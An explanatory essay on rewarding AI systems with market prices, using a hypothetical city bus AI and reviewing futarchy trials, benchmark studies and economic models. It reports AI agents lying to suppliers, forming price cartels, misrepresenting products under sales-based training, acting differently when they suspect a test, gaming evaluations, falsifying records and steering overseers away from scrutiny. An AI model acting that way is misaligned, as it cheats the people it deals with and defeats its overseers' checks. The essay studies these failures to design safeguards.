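In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effect of using sales as the reward. They gave two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon and had them write sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personalities, who each compared two pitches for the same product and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new products and had GPT-4o check whether each pitch misrepresented the product.

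The Llama model trained on customers' thoughts beat its untrained version in about 56 percent of comparisons. Misrepresentation rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, the 14 percent increase reported in the paper's abstract. The abstract pairs this increase with a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 percent. A "sale" here is a win over a competing pitch, and no customer spent any money.

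Qwen's results fit the idea of a bargain less well. When El and Zou trained Qwen only on winning pitches, misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, but the model won just 50.1 percent of comparisons, almost no gain. The largest change came when the models wrote social media posts to attract readers. Qwen's win rate rose to 57.5 percent, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Llama also won more readers after the same training, but its share of posts with disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

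The instructions told the models to stay truthful, so an instruction alone doesn't seem to be enough protection. People also preferred the trained pitches, choosing the trained Llama's descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they, like the simulated customers, saw only the descriptions. In a real shop, a buyer whose headphones don't work can return them and warn others, which might discourage some misrepresentation. Passengers can warn others about a bus that is always late, but they probably wouldn't notice slightly worn brakes.

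### Telling an AI to make money

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has a benchmark in which an AI runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The AI's instructions are to do whatever it takes to end the year with as much money as possible, and its score is its final bank balance.

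In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model ran a vending business alone six times. Models also competed in an "arena," where their machines were at the same location. A false statement counted as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time or the model's written reasoning showed it had invented the number on purpose.

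| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never colluded |

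One of Opus 5.5's lies shows how dishonesty can be profitable. It was buying sodas for $1.35 each, and its supplier had refused to lower the price. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

The most profitable model, GPT-6 Astra, never lied, so lying was not necessary for a high score. Its lead over GPT-6 Sol is small, though. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* reports a margin of about $1,074 either way on Astra's average, which is roughly the size of that lead. The models also differ in general ability, so their scores don't show how much any of them gained by lying. Comparing the same model with and without an instruction to be honest would be more informative.

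The cartels are the closest of these behaviours to an AI moving its own target. Opus 5 agreed with its rivals to change the price instead of finding out what customers would pay in a competitive market. The trading programs in the previous section kept profits up without communicating, whereas the vending models could email each other. A city that used fare revenue as its objective would have to watch for price-fixing if several AIs ran competing bus routes.

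It is unclear how these models would behave in a real market. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the simulation doesn't prove that Opus 5 would do the same in a live business. Lying might be less profitable there because real suppliers can share information, check invoices or sue, but it might be more profitable if they trust a customer whose earlier orders went smoothly. A model told to do whatever it takes may also treat lying as part of its task.

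Some models also suspect that the market isn't real. Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the benchmark's research paper, including details of how the simulation calculates sales. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and came twelfth. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic, their developer, says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

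### When competition helps the buyer

AIs can compete without becoming less honest. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, under certain conditions, a user can do about as well with several misaligned AIs as with one perfectly aligned AI. In their example, a doctor consults AIs sponsored by different drug companies. Each AI wants the patient to recover but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If the favouritism cancels out across companies, the average of the AIs' goals is exactly the doctor's goal.

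More generally, some weighted mixture of the AIs' goals must come close to what the user wants, but no single AI has to be well aligned. In one version of the model, the user tests every AI and hires the one she would do best with. The competing companies then have to offer an AI that serves her nearly as well as an aligned one would. In experiments with ethical judgements, film ratings and opinion polls, Collina and colleagues found that the best mixture of many AIs matched a person's views more closely than the best single AI did.

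This is compatible with El and Zou's results, because their customers couldn't test the product and both competing pitches came from sellers who wanted to make the sale. If every bus AI gains from making its service look more punctual than it is, no mixture of their goals will remove that shared bias. Competition could help if the city can measure how well each AI runs a trial route, but much less if the city can only read their proposals.

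### How prices can restrain a misaligned AI

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), the economist Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements models a different way in which prices might affect an AI's behaviour. In his model, many identical firms each give an AI a fixed amount of computing power. The AI can use it for the firm's work or divert some to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without doing what the evaluation is supposed to measure. The firm's owner can't enforce how the AI uses the computing power.

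If the AI diverts an amount *b*, it maximises

*m* × Π + *f*(*b*)

Here Π is the firm's profit, *f*(*b*) is the AI's score on the unauthorised task, and *m* is the share of profits that people can expect to keep, given the risk of an economy-wide disaster. The AI stops diverting computing power when another unit would add as much to its score as it would take away from expected profits.

Falling wages restrain an AI that cares about profit by giving it more reason to return to useful work. When AIs across the economy divert computing power from useful work, workers have less AI help and become less productive, so firms want fewer of them and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable. Suppose output is proportional to *L*^0.6 × *a*^0.3, where *L* is labour and *a* is useful computing power. If every AI halves its useful computing power and wages stay the same,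 the extra profit from one more unit rises by 19 percent. If wages fall until everyone has a job again, it rises by 62 percent.

The risk of disaster has the opposite effect. Pinter assumes that more diversion makes a disaster likelier, and that the disaster destroys profits but not the AI's score. If a disaster would wipe out half of all output and its probability rises from 10 to 40 percent, *m* falls from 0.95 to 0.80. Useful work then becomes less attractive, while diversion is worth as much as before. In the example with wages, the two effects would cancel if diversion reduced *m* by about 38 percent. The model can therefore have two stable outcomes: AIs divert little because they expect profits to be safe, or they divert a lot because they don't.

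Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates led to a single outcome with little diversion. This is weak evidence, because language models have no special way to measure how much other AIs care about profit. Pinter also finds, more usefully, that paying for more checks on AIs doesn't always help. When every firm checks more, AIs do more useful work and wages rise, which makes further useful work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. Moving some spending from computing power to checks can still leave people better off.

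None of this supports making a price the AI's objective. In the main version of Pinter's model, each AI is too small to affect any price and takes wages as given. Prices restrain it by making diversion expensive. This works only if the AI already cares about its firm's profit, because otherwise it would have no reason to respond to wages. The bus AI, by contrast, pursues the price itself and is large enough to move it. Pinter also considers a single AI that controls many firms and knows that diversion lowers their wage bill. Giving it more firms can increase or reduce diversion, so the reassuring result about wages doesn't automatically carry over.

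### What the safeguards leave open

The simplest safeguard is to bar the bus AI from trading, because even a small budget could move the price in a thin market. But the AI could still pay a contractor who happens to trade, or tell a friendly trader about its plans. It could also move the price by announcing a popular route that it never intends to run. The ban also rules out Hanson's remedy of letting decision makers trade, so the city would have to get the AI to publish its data and then check that the data was complete.

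A price that the AI can't influence seems safer, but it can only be used to set how much a result is worth. If the price itself were the AI's score, every action would earn the same score. For example, the city could find that people in other cities pay about $10 to avoid an hour's wait, and credit the AI with $10 for every hour of waiting it saves. The AI could not change the $10, but it could exaggerate the number of hours. Residents may also value their time differently from people elsewhere. And if the same AI planned buses in every city, there would be no outside price left to use.

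The city could limit persuasion by allowing the AI to send residents only timetables and notices of delays. People who don't answer to the AI would write the December form. The city could also settle the contract using a random sample of residents who had received no other messages from the AI. If they gave an average of 0.62 while everyone else gave 0.66, persuasion would probably explain the difference, and the extra 0.04 wouldn't count. But residents talk to one another, so some persuasion would still reach the sample, and even a timetable can influence people through what it lists first. Restricting messages also wouldn't stop the bus service itself from changing what people want, as in the district where residents without evening buses had stopped looking for evening jobs.

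Market rules can remove some opportunities for abuse. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that well-intentioned AIs may still learn to manipulate a market if its rules reward manipulation. Most exchanges process orders as they arrive, so an AI trader that learns of a bus breakdown a second before anyone else can sell to everyone whose offers are out of date. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects the orders that arrive within a short period and treats them as simultaneous, so traders compete on price instead of speed. But the bus AI would get a new price less often, and the auction wouldn't stop anyone from trading with themselves through two accounts.

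Inverso and colleagues also want exchanges to state their rules in a mathematical form that software can check. A proof could show that the exchange always respects its order of priority, but not that traders will behave honestly, because that depends on what they want and learn. Their position paper includes no experiment measuring how much better AIs behave under better rules.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes stronger separation. AI agents would trade in a market cut off from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and people would check transactions and other outputs before they affected the outside world. A city could let AIs practise in such a market, but it couldn't rely on that market alone for the December price, which has to reflect what real residents experience. Each connection that brings in this information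 also gives the AI a way to influence it.

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any single safeguard to be enough. They combine market design, safety requirements for individual agents, monitoring and regulation, and hope that the layers will fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses 10 percent of harmful actions and their failures are independent, one in 10,000 gets through. But if all four rely on the AI's own records, an AI that falsifies its records could get past them all at once, and the combined failure rate might be close to 10 percent.

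A human override protects the city only if someone notices the problem in time. Suppose an honest improvement would raise the AI's price by two cents and a hidden trick would raise it by ten. If the council discovers the trick, it cancels the plan and the AI gains nothing. An AI that maximizes only the average price would still choose the trick unless the chance of discovery was above 80 percent. If discovery also carried a ten-cent penalty, a chance above 40 percent would be enough to deter the AI, but it would have more to gain from hiding the trick. It would also have a reason to discourage the council from looking, perhaps by flooding it with reports or making sure every investigation delayed a popular route.

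## Correcting for short horizons and for catastrophes

A contract on next December's rating gives the bus AI no reason to protect the rating in later years. If the AI stops replacing old buses, it can spend the savings on popular routes, and passengers may not notice for years. The city could open a contract now on the rating in ten years, but its price will be much lower than the rating that traders expect.

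Suppose they expect 0.62. At 5 percent interest, a dollar in the bank grows to about $1.63 in ten years, so the contract is worth only

0.62 / 1.05^10 ≈ 0.38

today. This is ordinary discounting. It isn't a mistake, and the AI can undo it by multiplying the price by 1.63. It causes trouble only when the AI compares benefits that arrive at different times. Suppose repainting the buses would raise next year's rating by 0.02, and a new bridge would raise the rating in ten years by 0.03. Discounted at 5 percent, the paint is worth 1.9 cents and the bridge 1.8, so the AI would choose the paint. But an interest rate only compares money now with money later. Whether residents' satisfaction in ten years matters less than their satisfaction next year is a separate question, which the city has to answer for itself.

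Traders' reluctance to tie up their money makes the forecast worse. If the ten-year contract trades at 36 cents when it should trade at 38, someone who buys and holds it can expect about 5.6 percent a year, hardly more than the bank pays. A contract on next year's rating underpriced by the same proportion would return about 11 percent. Mistakes about the distant future can last a long time because correcting them pays so little.

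Merkle's contract gives each annual poll 5 percent less weight than the one before, so the first ten polls get 1 − 0.95^10 of the total weight, or about 40 percent, and all the polls after the fiftieth get 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. If ratings would otherwise stay at 0.60, an AI that maximised this measure would accept a rating of zero in every year after the fiftieth to raise ratings by 0.12 in each of the first ten. Traders who put a high price on such a plan would be forecasting correctly, so the fault would lie in the weights.

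### Managers who watch the share price

Of the cases researchers have studied, company managers come closest to agents rewarded by a market price. In 1989 the economist Jeremy Stein published a model in which managers sacrifice future earnings to try to raise today's share price, even though investors know exactly what the managers are doing.

Here is a simplified version. The manager of a bus company can add *b* million dollars to this year's profit by putting off repairs, which will cost *b* + 0.05*b*² million later, so the company loses 0.05*b*² million overall. Investors see the profit but not the repairs. Since high profits usually mean a healthy company, each unexpected million adds $2 million to the company's market value. If the manager gives today's market value a weight of 20 percent and the company's true value a weight of 80 percent, she maximises

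0.2 × 2*b* − 0.8 × 0.05*b*²

which gives *b* = 5. Investors can work this out too, so they subtract $5 million from the profit she reports, and the market value is correct. But if she did all the repairs, her profit would be $5 million lower than investors expected, and they would undervalue the company by $10 million. She therefore keeps putting off repairs, which costs the company $1.25 million and deceives nobody.

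The bus AI could end up in the same position. If traders assume that it skimps on brake maintenance, it gets no reward for maintaining the brakes properly until they find out. Publishing the maintenance records would solve this problem, but making traders better at forecasting would not.

Edmans, Fang and Huang (2017), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, looked for short-termism around the dates when chief executives' shares vest, meaning the executives become free to sell them. Companies were more likely to buy back their own shares and to announce takeovers in quarters when more shares were due to vest. Returns over the two to three years after a buyback, and the four years after a takeover, were also worse when more shares were vesting. Chief executives sold their own shares soon after the buybacks, which suggests that the companies weren't buying just because the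 shares were cheap. The poor returns also suggest that investors were fooled for a while, which doesn't happen in Stein's model.

A related study by Edmans, Fang and Katharina Lewellen indicates the size of the effect. According to the trade publication CFO, when the amount vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation higher, annual growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2 percent of the company's assets, or 11 percent of the average investment rate. *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* also links shorter vesting periods to lower long-term investment.

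Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, studied the profit forecasts that Wall Street analysts publish, which managers treat as targets. Companies that only just met the forecast had slower growth in research spending and produced less innovation afterwards, while managers who only just missed it received lower pay. Using a model of the whole economy, Terry estimated that this pressure slows growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers social welfare by about 1 percent, yet raises the value of companies by about 1 percent (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The costs of short-termism?*, 2023). Companies gain value because targets discipline managers whose interests differ from their shareholders', while society loses because much of the benefit of the lost research would have gone to people other than the shareholders. An AI rewarded for a company's value would therefore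 be rewarded for this short-termism.

Some efforts to meet targets change only the accounts. *Living up to Analyst Expectations* (Shore, 2023) uses brokerage mergers, which change the mix of habitually optimistic and pessimistic analysts who follow a company. Reported earnings moved one-for-one with the resulting change in forecasts. Most of the adjustment came from accruals, which are accounting entries for income and costs not yet received or paid in cash. An AI that reports its own results would have similar opportunities.

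Yet share prices depend heavily on the distant future. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist says that shareholders wait an average of 10 to 20 years for the payments they are buying. If the weights on those payments shrink steadily, an average of 20 years means that 60 percent of the price comes from payments more than ten years away, as in Merkle's contract. With an average of 10 years, the figure is about 35 percent. The Japan Times likewise interprets the high valuations of AI companies as a sign that investors expect enormous profits. Such valuations reward companies for investing now, but they don't prove that the investments are good.

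The evidence on managers therefore suggests that their short-term decisions come less from investors' impatience than from what investors can't see and when managers can sell their shares. For the bus AI, the date on which its designers calculate its score has the same effect as the date on which a manager can sell. The designers could score this year's decisions by the ratings in several later years, much as companies spread vesting over time. The AI would then gain less from boosting the rating in any one December, but it would also learn more slowly from its mistakes.

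### Contracts that pay only survivors

Suppose an AI that controls much more than buses proposes releasing an engineered bacterium that removes soot from the streets. The release has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone; otherwise, it would raise the average rating from 0.61 to 0.64. If extinction counts as a rating of zero, the expected rating is 0.9 × 0.64, or 0.576, which is below 0.61, so the AI should reject the plan. The adoption contract would still trade near $0.64, because only the outcomes in which a buyer survives affect what she will pay. If everyone dies, she can't collect on the contract, but she couldn't have spent the money she paid for it either.

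Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give a general version of this result. Let *M* be today's value of an extra dollar at some future date, which depends on what has happened by then. A contract that will pay *Y* is worth the average of *MY*, and a contract that will pay a certain dollar is worth the average of *M*. After extinction *M* is zero, so those outcomes add nothing to either average. The first price divided by the second is

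E[*MY* | *M* > 0] / E[*M* | *M* > 0]

and the chance of extinction has cancelled out.

Smaller disasters can distort a price in either direction. Suppose a contract pays $1 after a disaster that has a 10 percent chance of happening. If the disaster would make money worth half as much, the contract should trade at about 5 cents. If it would leave people so poor that an extra dollar mattered twice as much, the contract should trade at about 18 cents. A separate market on the future value of money could help the AI correct these prices. This correction doesn't work for extinction, because money would then have no value.

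A trader who knows how dangerous the bacterium is has another reason to push its price down, since her own life is at risk. Refunds would help her just as they helped the tenth resident block the night buses. But traders who didn't believe her could push the price back up, and the AI couldn't tell from the price whether she was an expert or a crank.

Alignment researchers have suggested that the prices of ordinary goods should reflect the risk of extinction. Suppose everyone knows there is a 10 percent chance the world will end on 1 June. People paying in advance should offer 10 percent less for strawberries delivered in July than in May, because they may not be alive to eat them. A new freezer should lose less of its value, because part of its useful life comes before June. An AI could compare the prices of perishable and durable goods to work out how likely people thought extinction was.

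Nobody gets rich by correcting these prices. If the market ignores the danger, someone who recognizes it can sell her July strawberries at the full price and eat more in May. If the world ends, she has gained only the extra strawberries, and if it survives, she has none in July and no more money than she would have had anyway. In an ordinary market, people who forecast well make money and can then move prices further. Here, being right gives a trader no more money to trade with, so the price will reflect the danger only if most people already believe in it.

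### What interest rates reveal about AI

A trader could make money from a warning of extinction if other investors took fright before the disaster. The obvious place to try is the bond market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that bonds should also show whether investors expect transformative AI, which they define as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect to be either much richer or dead have less reason to save. With less money available to lend, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise. The standard formula is

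*r* = ρ + σ*g*

where *g* is the growth rate and σ is how strongly people want to spread their spending evenly over time. The term ρ is how much they discount the future, including the chance that they will not live to see it. In the original post, Chow and colleagues calculate that an increase in growth from 2 to 30 percent would raise the real rate from 3 to 31 percent, which corresponds to ρ = 1 percent and σ = 1. A 10 percent annual risk of extinction would add roughly 10 percentage points.

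Actual rates are far below this. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive soon or the market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, an investor could bet against long-term bonds. A bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose about 44 percent of its value if the rate rose from 1.6 to 3.6 percent. In March 2026 the rate was 2.75 percent, the highest in at least 20 years. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that this was within the historical range and far below what investors would demand if they expected 30 percent growth.

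The theory has better evidence for growth than for extinction. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates preceded faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and that surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries supported the link. They found essentially no direct evidence on extinction, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases differ from extinction because other savers remain in the economy when an individual dies.

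Critics doubt that expectations of AI would necessarily raise interest rates. People who expect disaster might save as usual, because their plans matter only if they survive. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI brings new goods, such as treatments that add decades to life, people may want to save more even though they expect to be richer. New goods have not had such a large effect in the past, so this objection weakens the argument that rates would rise but doesn't refute it.

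A more recent model by the economist Caleb Maresca reverses the prediction. According to its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI could raise growth from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this could happen if the gains go to people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may then expect to become poorer, so they save more. In an earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rise before the AI arrives, so whether rates rise or fall depends on the assumptions.

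Andrews and Farboodi studied bond yields, the returns that investors get from holding bonds, around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases where Metaculus users brought forward their median date for general AI. After correction for testing many bonds at once, the overall fall was statistically significant over the 15 trading days either side of a release (p = 0.039) but not over 30 (p = 0.132). Both p-values assume that release dates are random within each year.

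In simple theory, these falls mean that investors lowered their expectations of growth or of some extreme outcome. But *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that investors may have become more optimistic, because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes government bonds safer. It estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of $32 trillion of US debt. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields instead rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. However, Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models in this period were open-weight.

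The level of interest rates is therefore reasonable evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth soon, but it is a poor measure of extinction risk. Even if the theory were right, a 0.1 percent annual risk would add only about 0.1 percentage points to interest rates. By comparison, Halperin says that long-term rates have risen by more than 3 points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of the fight against inflation.

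Interest rates are also a dangerous objective. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that "doom" and "bliss" have identical effects on asset prices in its model, because an extra dollar is worthless to people who are dead or already have everything they want. An AI told to raise the long-term real rate could succeed by making everyone rich or by convincing investors that everyone was about to die.

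Share prices are harder still to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that shares in AI companies pay nothing if AI kills everyone, so their prices mostly reflect the good outcomes. A high price may not be a sign of optimism either, because investors may buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), this demand raises the price of AI shares relative to other shares, and a higher chance of extinction shrinks the difference. AI agents wrote most of that paper, and Chen says that one of its other results is wrong as stated, so the model is best treated as an illustration.

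### Making distant years and disasters count

Discounting is the easiest problem to fix. If the ten-year contract pays in units of an index fund, as Hanson proposed, it can trade at 0.62 instead of 0.38. But traders who correct a mistake still have to wait ten years for their reward, so the city would have to subsidise these markets more heavily to get the same amount of research.

A chain of one-year contracts would let traders collect sooner. The first would pay whatever the second was trading at next December, the second would pay the price of the third a year later, and so on until the tenth paid the actual rating. Each trader would mainly need to forecast what the next year's traders will think. If each of the ten contracts added an independent error of 0.01, the typical error in the first price would be about 0.032, which is larger than the three-cent gap between the night-bus prices.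 If each added an overestimate of 0.005, the first price would be 0.05 too high. The chain also gives manipulators ten closing prices to attack, and it doesn't correct for extinction because every contract still pays only survivors.

To account for extinction, the contract has to settle on something people can observe while alive. A bet on a physics question, for example, might settle on a published result. A panel of experts could estimate the chance that the bacterium would kill everyone, and the contract could pay the rating multiplied by one minus that chance. If the panel said 10 percent, the contract would be worth 0.576, and the AI would reject the plan. The panel would have to report before the release, because experts who had lived through a safe year might decide that the danger had been small.

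This makes the price depend on the panel's judgement. The bacterium stops being worthwhile when the chance of extinction exceeds about 4.7 percent. If the panel said 1 percent when the true figure was 10 percent, the contract would trade at about 0.634 and the AI would go ahead. Traders who knew the true figure would have no reason to correct the price, since they would be paid according to the panel's figure. The AI would also gain from making the plan look safer to the panel, even if it wasn't. One suggestion is to require anyone who claims a plan is deadly, or safe, to supply a computer model that fits the known data, but nobody seems to have worked out how to judge between the models.

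Even with a perfect panel, the measure would give extinction too little weight. It counts extinction as a zero, as if it were one very bad year, but extinction also removes all later years and everyone who would have lived in them. If a different plan had the same 10 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise raised the rating to 0.70, its expected rating would be 0.63, and the AI would choose it over leaving things at 0.61.

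A fixed limit avoids this by taking some choices away from the market. The city could forbid any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, however high its price. Someone still has to estimate the chance, and a limit written in advance can block a useful action or fail to cover a new danger. But a mistake in the price can no longer make the AI accept a risk that the reviewers have recognised.

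The limit also has to apply to the AI's actions as a whole. If the AI takes 1,000 separate actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.5 percent, almost as high as for the bacterium. The city would have to set a total risk allowance for the AI each year and have people who don't depend on the AI's own reports track how much it had used.

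## Testing the signal before an AI depends on it

The city can't work out from theory how often its market will fail in these ways, so it has to run the market and find out. Few organisations have done this. Hanson first posted his idea of decision markets on 25 April 1996. In Overcoming Bias' *My Best Idea* (2026), he wrote that only concrete trials can settle the details. He added that organisations had been unwilling to hold them because their decisions are so political, but that some trials had at last begun.

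### What happened when prices made the decisions

The clearest result comes from a market in which 162 social scientists bet on whether each of 41 published online experiments would give the same result if repeated. Felix Holzmeister and colleagues, who ran the market, had promised to repeat the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random. Ten of the 12 high-priced experiments gave the same result, compared with four of the 12 low-priced ones. If prices carried no information, a gap at least that large would appear in either direction about 4 percent of the time.

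These traders only had to forecast a fact, though, since repeating an experiment doesn't change whether its finding is true. Bus traders have to forecast what a decision will cause. The rule also made cheating harder, because a very low price led to a test just as a very high one did. Someone who pushes down the price of night buses can expect to avoid a test, because the AI then never runs them.

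A grants contest at Optimism, the organisation behind a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain, was closer to the bus problem. Optimism published its question in advance: would markets or its usual grants council pick projects that grew more? Growth meant the increase in the dollar value of assets people had deposited with a project on the Superchain. Forecasters traded with play money on how much each of 22 projects would grow in 84 days if it received 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The five projects with the highest forecasts got grants, and the council chose five from the same list.

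Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 5,898 trades by 430 forecasters, excluding 4,122 suspected bots. The market's and the council's selections had two projects in common. The market's selection grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's, mostly because of Balancer & Beets, a project the council had ranked sixth and missed choosing by one point. The markets picked the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst.

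The forecasts were much too high. For the five winning projects, they added up to about $239 million of growth, but actual growth was about $31 million. A forecast of no growth would have been off by $31 million, while the market's forecasts were off by $208 million. The favourite, Rocket Pool, was forecast to gain $59 million and gained nothing, and people seem to have been confused about which of its deposits counted. Optimism suggests several causes, including that forecasters had no real money to lose and that projects had a reason to push up their own prices. Forecasts that are all too high by the same amount would still work for an AI that only ranks projects, but not for one that has to decide whether any of them is worth the money.

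*InfoFi Domain*, a report by the people who ran the markets, presents the same contest as a 219-fold improvement, with $61.50 of growth per OP from the markets and $0.28 from the council. The ratio is so large because the council's figure is close to zero. If the council's projects had grown by another $1 million in total, the ratio would have been about 27. A council member objected that the council had little more than a list of names to work from, and that a random selection would have been a better comparison. Optimism replied that the council had been free to collect its usual information.

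A market can also pick projects that grow without the grants causing that growth. The projects ranked fifth and sixth had almost identical prices, 0.41237 and 0.41201, but only the fifth got a grant. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* used this cutoff to estimate the effect of the grants. Projects with grants appeared to grow more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for how each project had been growing since December. The 8,514 daily observations came from only 22 projects, five of which had grants, so the contest can't show that the grants had no effect.

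MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, has used markets to make more decisions. It serves DAOs, organisations that hold money in common and govern themselves through software. Each proposal has an adoption market and a rejection market in the DAO's token. According to Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, a proposal passes if the token's average price over the trading period is at least 3 percent higher in the adoption market than in the rejection market. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025) counted 62 decisions for nine DAOs between November 2023 and early 2025. Decisions from May 2024 onward drew an average of 246 trades each, at about $219 per trade, or $54,000 per decision. Decision markets now govern $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*.

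That growth shows that people are willing to use these markets, but not that the markets lead to good decisions. That is hard to judge because nobody sees what a rejected proposal would have done, and a token's price also moves with the rest of the cryptocurrency market.

MetaDAO has faced at least one serious attack. A founder known as Prophet said in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* that Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's token below its market price, and spent $250,000 trying to push the markets toward approval. Other traders bet against him and the proposal failed. This is encouraging, but it is a founder's account of one failed attack, and a successful attack might have looked like an ordinary approval.

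*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes an attack that could work even if everyone understood it. A consultant asks a DAO for $1 million for work it doesn't need. The token will be worth $0.98 if the proposal passes and $1.00 if it fails. A proposal needs a 2 percent lead here, so he has to keep the market's price for the token if the proposal passes at $1.02, and he overpays by four cents for every token that others sell him. If they sell him 10 million tokens, he loses $400,000 on them but still comes out $600,000 ahead before the cost of the work. The attack fails only if they sell him more than 25 million. The post concludes that a trusted person has to screen proposals. MetaDAO already has something like this. Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* lists six key-holders, any three of whom can remove or cancel a proposal.

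Bittensor, a network that pays AI projects in a currency called TAO, has used prices to divide money continuously. From February 2025, each project had its own token, and its share of newly issued TAO depended on that token's price. If three tokens traded at 2, 1 and 1 TAO, the projects received 50, 25 and 25 percent. A project could therefore keep collecting rewards while its investors were leaving, as long as its token was still expensive. Prices were supposed to adjust the objective automatically, but in November 2025, after nine months, people replaced the rule with one based on flows, the TAO put into a project's token minus the TAO taken out. Neither rule is based on a measurement of how useful the AI is, so nobody can count how many of these decisions were right.

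Alignment researchers have tried the method on their own work too. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes using prediction markets to choose research projects for MARS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. Good papers from the chosen projects would by themselves be weak evidence that the markets chose well, because nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have produced.

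### A trial for the bus market

The city should begin by running its market without acting on the prices. Velora Growth Committee and Futarchy.fi's *PIP-72* proposes such a pilot, in which a DAO would lend $50,000 to non-binding markets and get the money back afterwards. One December bus rating a year is far too little to learn from, so the city could instead open markets on 1,000 minor route changes, each paying the average rating that people near the route give the service three months later.

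A dry run also tests the procedures for calculating results. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) explains that Optimism had to correct the table of rewards after its contest because a script had read a profit of 790 percent as 7.9. The error temporarily reduced some forecasters' prizes. A similar error in settlement could misdirect an AI's plans, and traders who expected the error would move the price to match.

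Once a few hundred contracts have settled, the city can compare the prices with the simplest forecast available, that each rating will be the same as last time. Suppose the typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is 0.020 for the market and 0.024 for the simple forecast. The market has then reduced the squared error by

1 − 0.020² / 0.024² ≈ 31%

The market signal should also beat the city's own planners and a basic statistical model that uses ticket data, since the AI could consult either for much less money.

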